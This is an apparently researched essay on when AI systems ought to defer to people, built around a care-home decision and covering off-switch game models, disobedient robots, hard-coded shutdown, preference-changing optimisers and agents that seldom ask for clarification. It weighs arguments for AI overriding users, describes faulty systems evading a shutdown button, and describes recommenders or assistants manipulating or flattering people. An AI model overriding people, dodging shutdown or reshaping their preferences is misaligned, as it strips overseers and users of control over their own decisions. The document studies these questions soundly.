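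A system that is certain the room is worth exactly 0.2 behaves very differently from one that is 60 per cent confident, although both value accepting it at 0.2. The certain system has nothing to learn from her, so for that system asking is worth 0.2(1 − e), which is less than 0.2 whenever e is above zero.

The thresholds also depend on the stakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a robot that may book a hotel for Alice, who would value the booking at anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a faultless Alice is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2 per cent removes this advantage. Although the robot is 90 per cent confident that Alice would value the booking positively, this threshold is far below the 10 per cent in the table because refusing a bad booking saves only 5 on average.

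Large possible losses, by contrast, strengthen the case for deferring. If an action has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50, the system should defer as long as e is below about 34 per cent.

For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula:

value of waiting = σ² × (average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

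The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is how much the robot benefits from her answers depending on what the action is worth. The paper gives the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch because the toddler's answers would hardly depend on what the action is worth.

Developers cannot ensure deference just by making the robot's uncertainty, σ, as large as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

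### How being torn counts against her

The system has to estimate e from a behavioural model. If the model treats the woman's four noes as slips from a steady yes, the estimate is 0.4. That is the break-even point for a system that is 60 per cent confident in the care home, and well past the break-even point for one that is 75 per cent confident.

More data make this worse, because a logit learner becomes almost certain that yes is better than no by 0.41. It then values acting at 0.41 and asking at 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.25, so it stops asking her.

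Treating hesitation as error has a similar effect. A learner that attributes her slowness to a close choice will predict more mistakes, even if she is slow because she is being careful. She may also be using the time to find something out. Suppose a visit to the home would reduce e from 0.5 to 0.1. Asking her today is worth 0.1, which is less than acting, but asking after the visit is worth 0.5. A system that treated e as fixed would override her today, when it should wait until after the visit.

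Waiting usually causes some loss, which the original game leaves out. In this example, waiting would be worthwhile if that loss, for instance from the risk of losing the room, were less than 0.3. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the game's assumptions, points out that the incentive to defer depends on feedback causing no such loss, the game lasting a single round, and the person being rational.

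If she cannot rank the two options, e has no clear meaning, because neither answer would be a mistake. The game then gives the system no reason to override her or to ask her. The reason to ask would have to be that the decision is hers to make, or that she will form a preference by making it.

### Disobedient robots and missing considerations

Overriding people can help them if the system's model is right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from someone who knows what she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot estimates her reward function from all her orders so far, then takes the best action under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

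They prove that, with a correct model, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The two do equally well only if she never errs. When the robot pools her orders, their errors tend to cancel out, as with Goldberg's formulas for psychologists' ratings. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only correct orders. People who made more errors eventually gained more from its disobedience, although the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

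The gain can become a loss if the model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations where the robot's model lacked some relevant features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and people could be worse off than with a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

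Suppose a learner knows about safety and fees but not about the woman's promise, and the care home is both safer and cheaper than her father's current arrangements. If the learner assumes that she wants safety and low fees, no weighting of the two makes staying at home the better option. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind follows an order only if at least one of its candidate reward functions makes the ordered action best. It would therefore override her every time she refused the care home, and would count each refusal as further evidence that she makes mistakes.

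They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would choose the same action. A model with all the relevant features nearly always would, so if the check fails often, that suggests a feature is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they were not.

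The test would catch the missing promise in the example above, because no weighting explains a refusal. But a learner that allowed that she might dislike safety could explain any single refusal that way, and would pass the test while being badly wrong about her.

Misjudging how rational a person is can change the actions of the ideal robot, which relies on prior beliefs as well as the person's orders, but not those of a robot that only picks the reward function under which the orders were most probable. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

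### Why a single best estimate never asks

The robot in Milli and colleagues' model learns from orders it receives whether or not it asks for them. A system that has to decide whether to ask needs to represent its own uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues prove this in a version of the off-switch game where the robot first learns from a set of the person's choices. If the person sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility, deferring is never optimal. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for her supervision to continue, but it isn't sufficient, because a robot with too little uncertainty, or too high an estimate of her errors, will still act alone.

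The proof uses the same reasoning as the case of the system that was certain the room was worth 0.2. One option is better by the robot's own figures, and the person will sometimes pick the other. The expected value of deferring to her is therefore a weighted average of the two options' values, which must be lower than that of the better option.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices and then decided whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the utilities never deferred. Robots that kept a range of possible utilities sometimes did, even when they only approximated the range. If asking carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty will not consult even a person who never errs.

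Standard reward models give each reply one score, so uncertainty about what the user wants would give a system that simply maximised the score no reason to ask. Chatbots do ask questions, but perhaps only because training rewarded asking, which would not make them ask more when they know less about the user.

The result also covers people who make no mistakes but look error-prone because they must choose between options they cannot rank. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot keeps such a person's competing utilities separate, neither acting nor doing nothing can beat deferring on every utility at once. The robot may still be unable to decide what to do, but it no longer has a reason to bypass the person.

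### The case for overriding people

People make mistakes that hurt them, and a system that always waits for instructions will let some of these mistakes happen. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control. The car should ignore the child, and it doesn't need a subtle estimate of the child's preferences to decide that.

If the woman cancels her father's carer by clicking the wrong button, the assistant can ask whether she meant to. People sometimes confirm things without reading them, so it could also hold the cancellation for a day. Overriding her is necessary only when the harm is about to happen and nobody can reach her in time, or when she would not recognise the mistake if someone pointed it out. A car about to hit a pedestrian meets the first condition, but choosing a care home rarely meets either.

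A better argument for overriding is that the system may know things that she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system should sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its deletion code is for.

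| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, she does best to approve only when she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer, the average rises to 1.75. Running the older code on the wrong computer does little harm, so asking about it isn't worth leaving her unsure which code she is approving.

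But this argument for acting alone applies only when the two are limited in what they can tell each other. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. An assistant that knows how often people like the woman's father fall at home can tell her. She would find it much harder to tell the assistant everything she knows about him and what her promise meant, so it makes more sense for her to decide. Partial communication has less predictable effects, and Garber and colleagues show that it can even make the best policy less deferential.

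*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) considers the reverse question of when people should defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts. It argues that people should treat a system's output as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. On this view, the woman should give the fall statistics a lot of weight but still consider them alongside what she knows herself.

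### The case against overriding people

The main objection is that the system estimates her errors with the same fallible model it uses to estimate what she wants. If that model leaves out her promise, the system will overestimate both the chance that the care home is right for her and the chance that her refusals are mistakes. In the off-switch game, both errors make it more likely to act without deferring to her. Her refusal was supposed to protect her from a wrong model, but the system uses that same model to dismiss her refusal as a mistake.

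Neth makes a similar point in reply to the suggestion that a system should not defer to a person if it expects her answers to be misleading. The suggestion sounds reasonable if the system's initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But the off-switch game appealed to researchers because it seemed to ensure deference without anyone having to specify the right reward function. If people can err, deference depends on the system's initial beliefs about what they want, and these are presumably as hard to specify as the reward function.

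A supporter of overriding could answer that the woman is fallible too, and that always deferring to her also relies on an estimate that she is usually right. This is a fair reply where someone can check the estimates. If the system has predicted falls better than she has for several years, its record is a good reason to trust it about falls. But there is no comparable record for how much a promise should count, and her behaviour alone cannot show which of her answers are errors. So a system can have good evidence that she is wrong about the risk of a fall and hardly any that she is wrong to refuse the home.

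The other objection is that people have a claim to make certain decisions even if they make them badly. The basic game leaves this out, because its payoffs depend only on the outcome. A designer could add a value v for her making the decision herself, so that asking is worth 0.6 − e + v. With v at 0.1, the system would defer until e reached 0.5 instead of 0.4. But if she has a right to decide, a bonus misrepresents it, since a system that became confident enough would still override her.

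This right has limits. The woman might ask the assistant to handle small decisions, or to stop her from agreeing to anything on the evening after a visit, and following those instructions would respect her choice. Her father also has a claim, because he is the one who would have to move. That is a good reason to ask him too, but it does not give the assistant a claim to decide.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that systems aim to preserve people's power to reach their own goals, whatever those are. Such a system would expect people to make mistakes, so it would ask them to confirm their choices. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a higher estimate of human error makes the robot less likely to consult people. The proposed system would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, so that people could plan around them.

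### Making deference a rule

Designers can require deference separately if it is too fragile when it depends on an estimate of human error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which a tenth of systems have a reward function with a sign error. Half of these reach a situation where they mistake a loss of 50 for a gain and carry on when the person tells them to shut down. These cases reduce the average payoff by 2.5, while the most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so people are better off without the system.

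A hard-coded off switch solves this problem. The person can order a safe action worth 1 and shut down any system that disobeys, which gives an average payoff of 0.9. Carey argues that a shutdown button exists for cases where every other precaution has failed, so it should not depend on the system having the right beliefs. However, a faulty system may find a way to avoid situations in which the button works.

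*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) splits a system's objective into five parts ranked in strict priority, with deference above task success. The paper proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation even when the system has learned each part imperfectly. Benavoli and colleagues similarly recommend giving shutdown instructions absolute priority. They explain that a large fixed bonus for obeying would not be enough. If the bonus were 100 and each completed task were worth 1, a system with 101 tasks left would score higher by ignoring the instruction.

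Strict priority suits an instruction to shut down because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its effects. Benavoli and colleagues compare it to switching off an aeroplane's autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is on board. Strict priority is harder to apply to every instruction a person gives. In the care-home case, stopping also affects the outcome, because if the assistant does nothing, the offer lapses and the woman's father stays at home.

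A rule of deference also has to specify which of her answers the assistant should follow. If she says yes on Monday and no on Thursday, following the latest answer works well for anything she can easily reverse, such as booking a visit. Before giving up her father's flat, the assistant could tell her that her answers have differed and ask whether she wants more time.

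## Systems that make people more consistent or remove their pauses

Developers can reduce the mismatch between a behavioural model and a person by improving the model or by changing how the person answers. If the woman in the care-home case gave the same answer every time, a logit learner would predict her answers perfectly. Whether that is an improvement depends on what made her consistent.

### Teaching annotators the assumed rule

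Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit a learning algorithm's assumptions. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants then chose between short paths shown in pairs.

There is more than one sensible way to compare two unfinished paths. Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from its destination. One path collects two coins in three moves but ends five moves away, with a score so far of −1. The other heads straight for the destination and ends one move away, with a score of −3. The coin-collecting path is ahead, but if there are no more coins, it can finish on 44 at most, while the direct path can finish on 46.

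RLHF methods usually assume that people compare paths by their scores so far. A rival model assumes that people compare how far each path falls short of the best play. In this game, that is equivalent to comparing the best final score still possible after each path.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. They displayed the relevant figure beside each path, taught people to calculate and apply it, or changed only the question. Instead of asking which path people preferred, they asked which had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule, without and then with the intervention.

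| Intervention | People per group | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Trained people in the rule | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Trained people, then gave them a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Showing people the figure or training them shifted their choices a long way towards the score-so-far rule, while rewording the question had only a small effect. Choices shifted less towards the other rule, partly because people's untrained choices already fitted it better. The groups were small, so the smaller shifts are uncertain. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one reworded question significantly shifted answers towards a rule the researchers were not targeting, so a developer could steer annotators by accident.

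After the training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the rule based on the best possible final score but only 4.2 for the rule based on the score so far. Many people had evidently applied a rule they often disagreed with.

Training also reduced hesitation. The untrained group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs, compared with 9 for people trained in the best-final-score rule and 3 for those trained in the score-so-far rule. Trained people would look more confident to a learner, although they had simply learned a procedure that nearly always gives an answer.

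Most of the interventions led to better reward functions, which the researchers could check because they had set the scoring themselves. The exception was training people in the score-so-far rule and then testing them on the same game, which produced reward functions that performed poorly. The researchers attribute this mainly to the data lacking certain informative pairs. The learner can therefore get people's goal wrong even when they conform to the assumed model.

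Training people is harmless when they already have a goal and need only an agreed way to express it. A driver rating a navigation app might wonder whether a thumbs-up refers to the last turn or the whole journey, and telling her which one doesn't change where she wants to go.

Correcting a factual mistake is also harmless. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A labeller who expects the car to drive perfectly may prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may go over the edge. In an experiment with people, changing their beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Developers can give labellers an accurate picture of the system, but an inaccurate one could shift their answers too.

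When training gives people a rule that already sets the goal, it produces the data that the model later learns from. Suppose a care company teaches the woman always to choose the option with the lower risk of a fall, then asks her its question ten times, and she says yes every time. The logit model now fits her answers perfectly, but the fit shows only that the training worked, because her answers record the company's rule. Her promise to her father no longer appears in the data, although nobody deleted a label.

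A developer can guard against this by asking trained annotators whether they agree with the rule, and by keeping their "can't tell" answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different rules. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it under one rule, but buying the ticket was a poor decision under another. Someone could similarly ask the woman which option is safer and which keeps her promise. She might answer each question consistently, and the conflict between her answers would still be visible.

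### Why an optimiser can gain by changing preferences

Systems may also change people without any developer intending it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by making a person's reward function depend on her state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though he did not want this at the start.

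Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases where the change is permanent. If the average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

The same arithmetic can favour talking a divided person into a firm view. Suppose an assistant makes the woman one proposal a week about her father's care and scores 1 whenever she approves. While she is torn, she approves six times in ten, so the assistant averages 0.6. If it could spend one week persuading her to take a firm view, it would score nothing that week and 1 every week afterwards. Over n weeks it would total n − 1 with persuasion and 0.6n without, so persuasion gives the higher total from the third week on. The gain doesn't depend on which view she settles on, because after a firm no the assistant could propose keeping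 her father at home and score just as well.

An assistant that looked only one week ahead would have no incentive to persuade her. But a short horizon can also favour clickbait, which attracts people today and makes them trust the site less later. A system may have to plan further ahead to learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

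A more basic difficulty is deciding which of a person's preferences to use when judging the change. The paper compares eight standards and finds a drawback in each.

| Preferences that count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Allows any change that she ends up approving of |
| Those she has at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
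| Those she would have developed without the system | Rules out helping her to do better than that |
| Those she has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
| One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
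| Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the system's policy at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

Sticking to a person's starting preferences can go badly, even though it sounds like the safest of these approaches because the system gains nothing directly from changing them. Carroll and colleagues give an example borrowed from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into becoming a poet. He comes to hate that life, but the assistant keeps pushing because it still serves the preferences he started with.

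The last standard is the most cautious. If the woman could become either firmly for the care home or firmly against it, talking her into one view would fail the standard, because the other version of her would object. Telling her the correct fees might pass, since both versions would probably want her to know them. The standard seems sensible for someone who is torn, but many useful actions would fail it because they would displease at least one person she might become.

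Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence people would welcome. Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates piano lessons and later loves playing. The mathematics doesn't show which changes are legitimate. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar limit for mistaken choices, which can't be identified from behaviour alone.

### How strong the case against recommenders is

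Carroll and colleagues' analysis applies most directly to recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard RLHF has a related weakness. People judge a chatbot's reply after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information, not only by answering better.

These predictions come from proofs and small invented examples, and the paper has no measurements of real users. It shows that an ideal optimiser would change people under certain conditions. It doesn't show whether any commercial recommender has found a strategy for doing so, or how far people's tastes would shift if one had.

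Growing predictability would not show that a recommender had made its users more consistent. It may predict a user better this year than last because it has learned her tastes, because it now shows her a narrower range of things, or because her tastes have changed. In the two-self model of a platform, more gripping content can also lengthen visits without changing what anyone values.

A good test would randomly assign people to a recommender that optimises long-term clicks or to one that doesn't, and later offer everyone the same unfiltered choice. If the first group's choices had become easier to predict even then, the recommender would probably have changed the people and not just what they saw. Without such a comparison, the claim that recommenders make people more predictable rests mainly on the incentive to do so.

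### Agents that seldom ask

The evidence is more direct for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers. When an instruction is unclear, an agent can ask the user what she meant, or it can guess and carry on. Guessing removes a pause in which she might have noticed that she hadn't decided what she wanted.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input), for a total of 20,160 runs.

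Agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs on incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6 per cent with the fourth. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers can probably make agents ask more often by changing the harness, without training a new model.

The table shows what happened when information was missing. The last column is the researchers' estimate of success if every agent that asked had received full instructions.

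| Missing information | Finished the task | Finished within the constraints | Estimate with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 14% | 12.5% | 37% |
| Background information | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0% | 3% |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as ever but broke the unstated constraints every time. It is partly unfair to count this against the agents, since they hadn't been told the constraints, but they could have asked what was off limits. They rarely did, which is why the estimate in the bottom row hardly improves. In the same way, an assistant could finish the task of booking a place for the woman's father by sending his medical records to six care homes.

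*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found large differences in how often slightly older models asked the user questions. Each model had 100 sessions on incomplete office tasks, with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 per cent of the way through the task, respectively, which may be too late if the agent has already paid a deposit.

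None of these tasks involved buying or booking things for real people. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does include a shopping test, which removes details such as "black" or "leather" from a request and reveals the original request if the agent asks. Huang and colleagues likewise judge every incomplete version against one intended task.

This is a fair test for a shopper who wants a black bag and forgot to mention the colour. It leaves out people like the woman, who has no complete request to reveal. An agent that asked her "care home or not?" would get a yes or a no, and the test would count the matter as clarified. To test for indecision, researchers would need users who want conflicting things or haven't made up their minds, and would have to credit agents for noticing.

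### What developers say they want

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

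According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the spec's foundational value is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as understanding and helping people pursue "what matters to them". Another of the five values is human agency, which means models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new passage in the spec covers how past conversations and stored memories should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

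This guidance could help the woman choose for herself, because a model that stored her answers could show her that she said yes on Monday and no on Thursday. But a model could also infer from those answers that safety is what really matters to her, and treat her noes as lapses. The value of human agency counts against doing that, though faithfulness to her intent does not settle the question, because her intent is divided.

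Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He considers the Model Spec solid overall but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. It sets out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic's outline of the document describes guidance on balancing helpfulness against other values, and on serving several parties at once: the company, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. These parties can want different things; for example, a care company might want its assistant to secure bookings quickly, while the woman using it wants time.

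Both documents state what the companies intend, and neither is evidence of how their models act. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI has said its models do not yet fully reflect the revised guidance.

### When a designed pause helps

Some writers want designers to deliberately restore pauses, which they call friction. *The Feeding Machine Is Back (and This Time It Works)*, an essay on Springer Nature Communities, compares modern assistants to the machine in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times* that feeds workers so they don't have to stop for lunch. The essay argues that people who never have to pause and weigh their choices stop feeling responsible for them, and that slowness can be good when decisions matter morally.

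Orlowski's *In Defence of Friction* gives a different reason: people stop noticing tools that work smoothly, so they forget that an AI system can be wrong. Orlowski favours interfaces that interrupt writers with questions, such as whether there is evidence for a claim, but let them ignore the questions.

Both essays make reasonable arguments, but neither tests whether pauses lead to better decisions. The comparison with lunch also has a weakness, because a worker's lunch break belongs to him, while a designer may impose a pause the user never wanted.

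In experiments on other questions, Nielsen and Rehbeck's lottery players usually corrected their own reversals, but people in Bayle and colleagues' online test of another rule corrected far fewer of their violations. Participants in both studies saw a contradiction and had time to think, so neither study shows that time alone would have helped.

In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, an ordinary confirmation window let participants go back and change an answer. They hardly ever did, even on cases where they contradicted themselves in other sessions. Everyone in that part of the study saw the window, so we can't tell how many slips it prevented, but their answers were still unstable.

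We would expect this if people meant each answer when they gave it. A confirmation step checks whether someone intended to press the button, and someone who is torn did intend to. The woman would confirm her yes on Monday and her no on Thursday. She would learn more from seeing the two answers together, or from a delay long enough to visit the home.

Pauses also take time and effort, so a pause is worth adding only if its expected benefit is greater than that burden. The expected benefit is the chance of a mistake, times the chance that the pause will catch it, times the loss that catching it would prevent. Suppose an agent gets 2 per cent of grocery orders wrong, each wrong order wastes £5, and the woman would spot half of them. Checking an order then saves her 5p on average, which hardly justifies her attention. If a hasty decision about the care home had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong,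 and a wrong one would waste £5,000, a pause that caught half of such mistakes would be worth £500. Pausing would still be a bad idea if the home gave the room to someone else while she waited.

The calculation assumes that she reads what she is confirming. If she doesn't, the confirmation has no chance of catching a mistake and is only a burden. Someone who approves fifty grocery orders a month may well get into the habit of clicking without reading, and then approve the care-home contract the same way. Adding a confirmation to every action could therefore make the important confirmations less effective.

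Companies can also put friction where it benefits them. A care home might let the woman sign with one click but require a phone call and a week's wait to cancel, and describe the wait as time for reflection.

She could avoid most of these problems by setting the pauses herself. She might tell her assistant to order groceries without asking, hold any contract for two days, and show her what she said last time before she signs. If the home was about to give the room away, she could shorten the wait.
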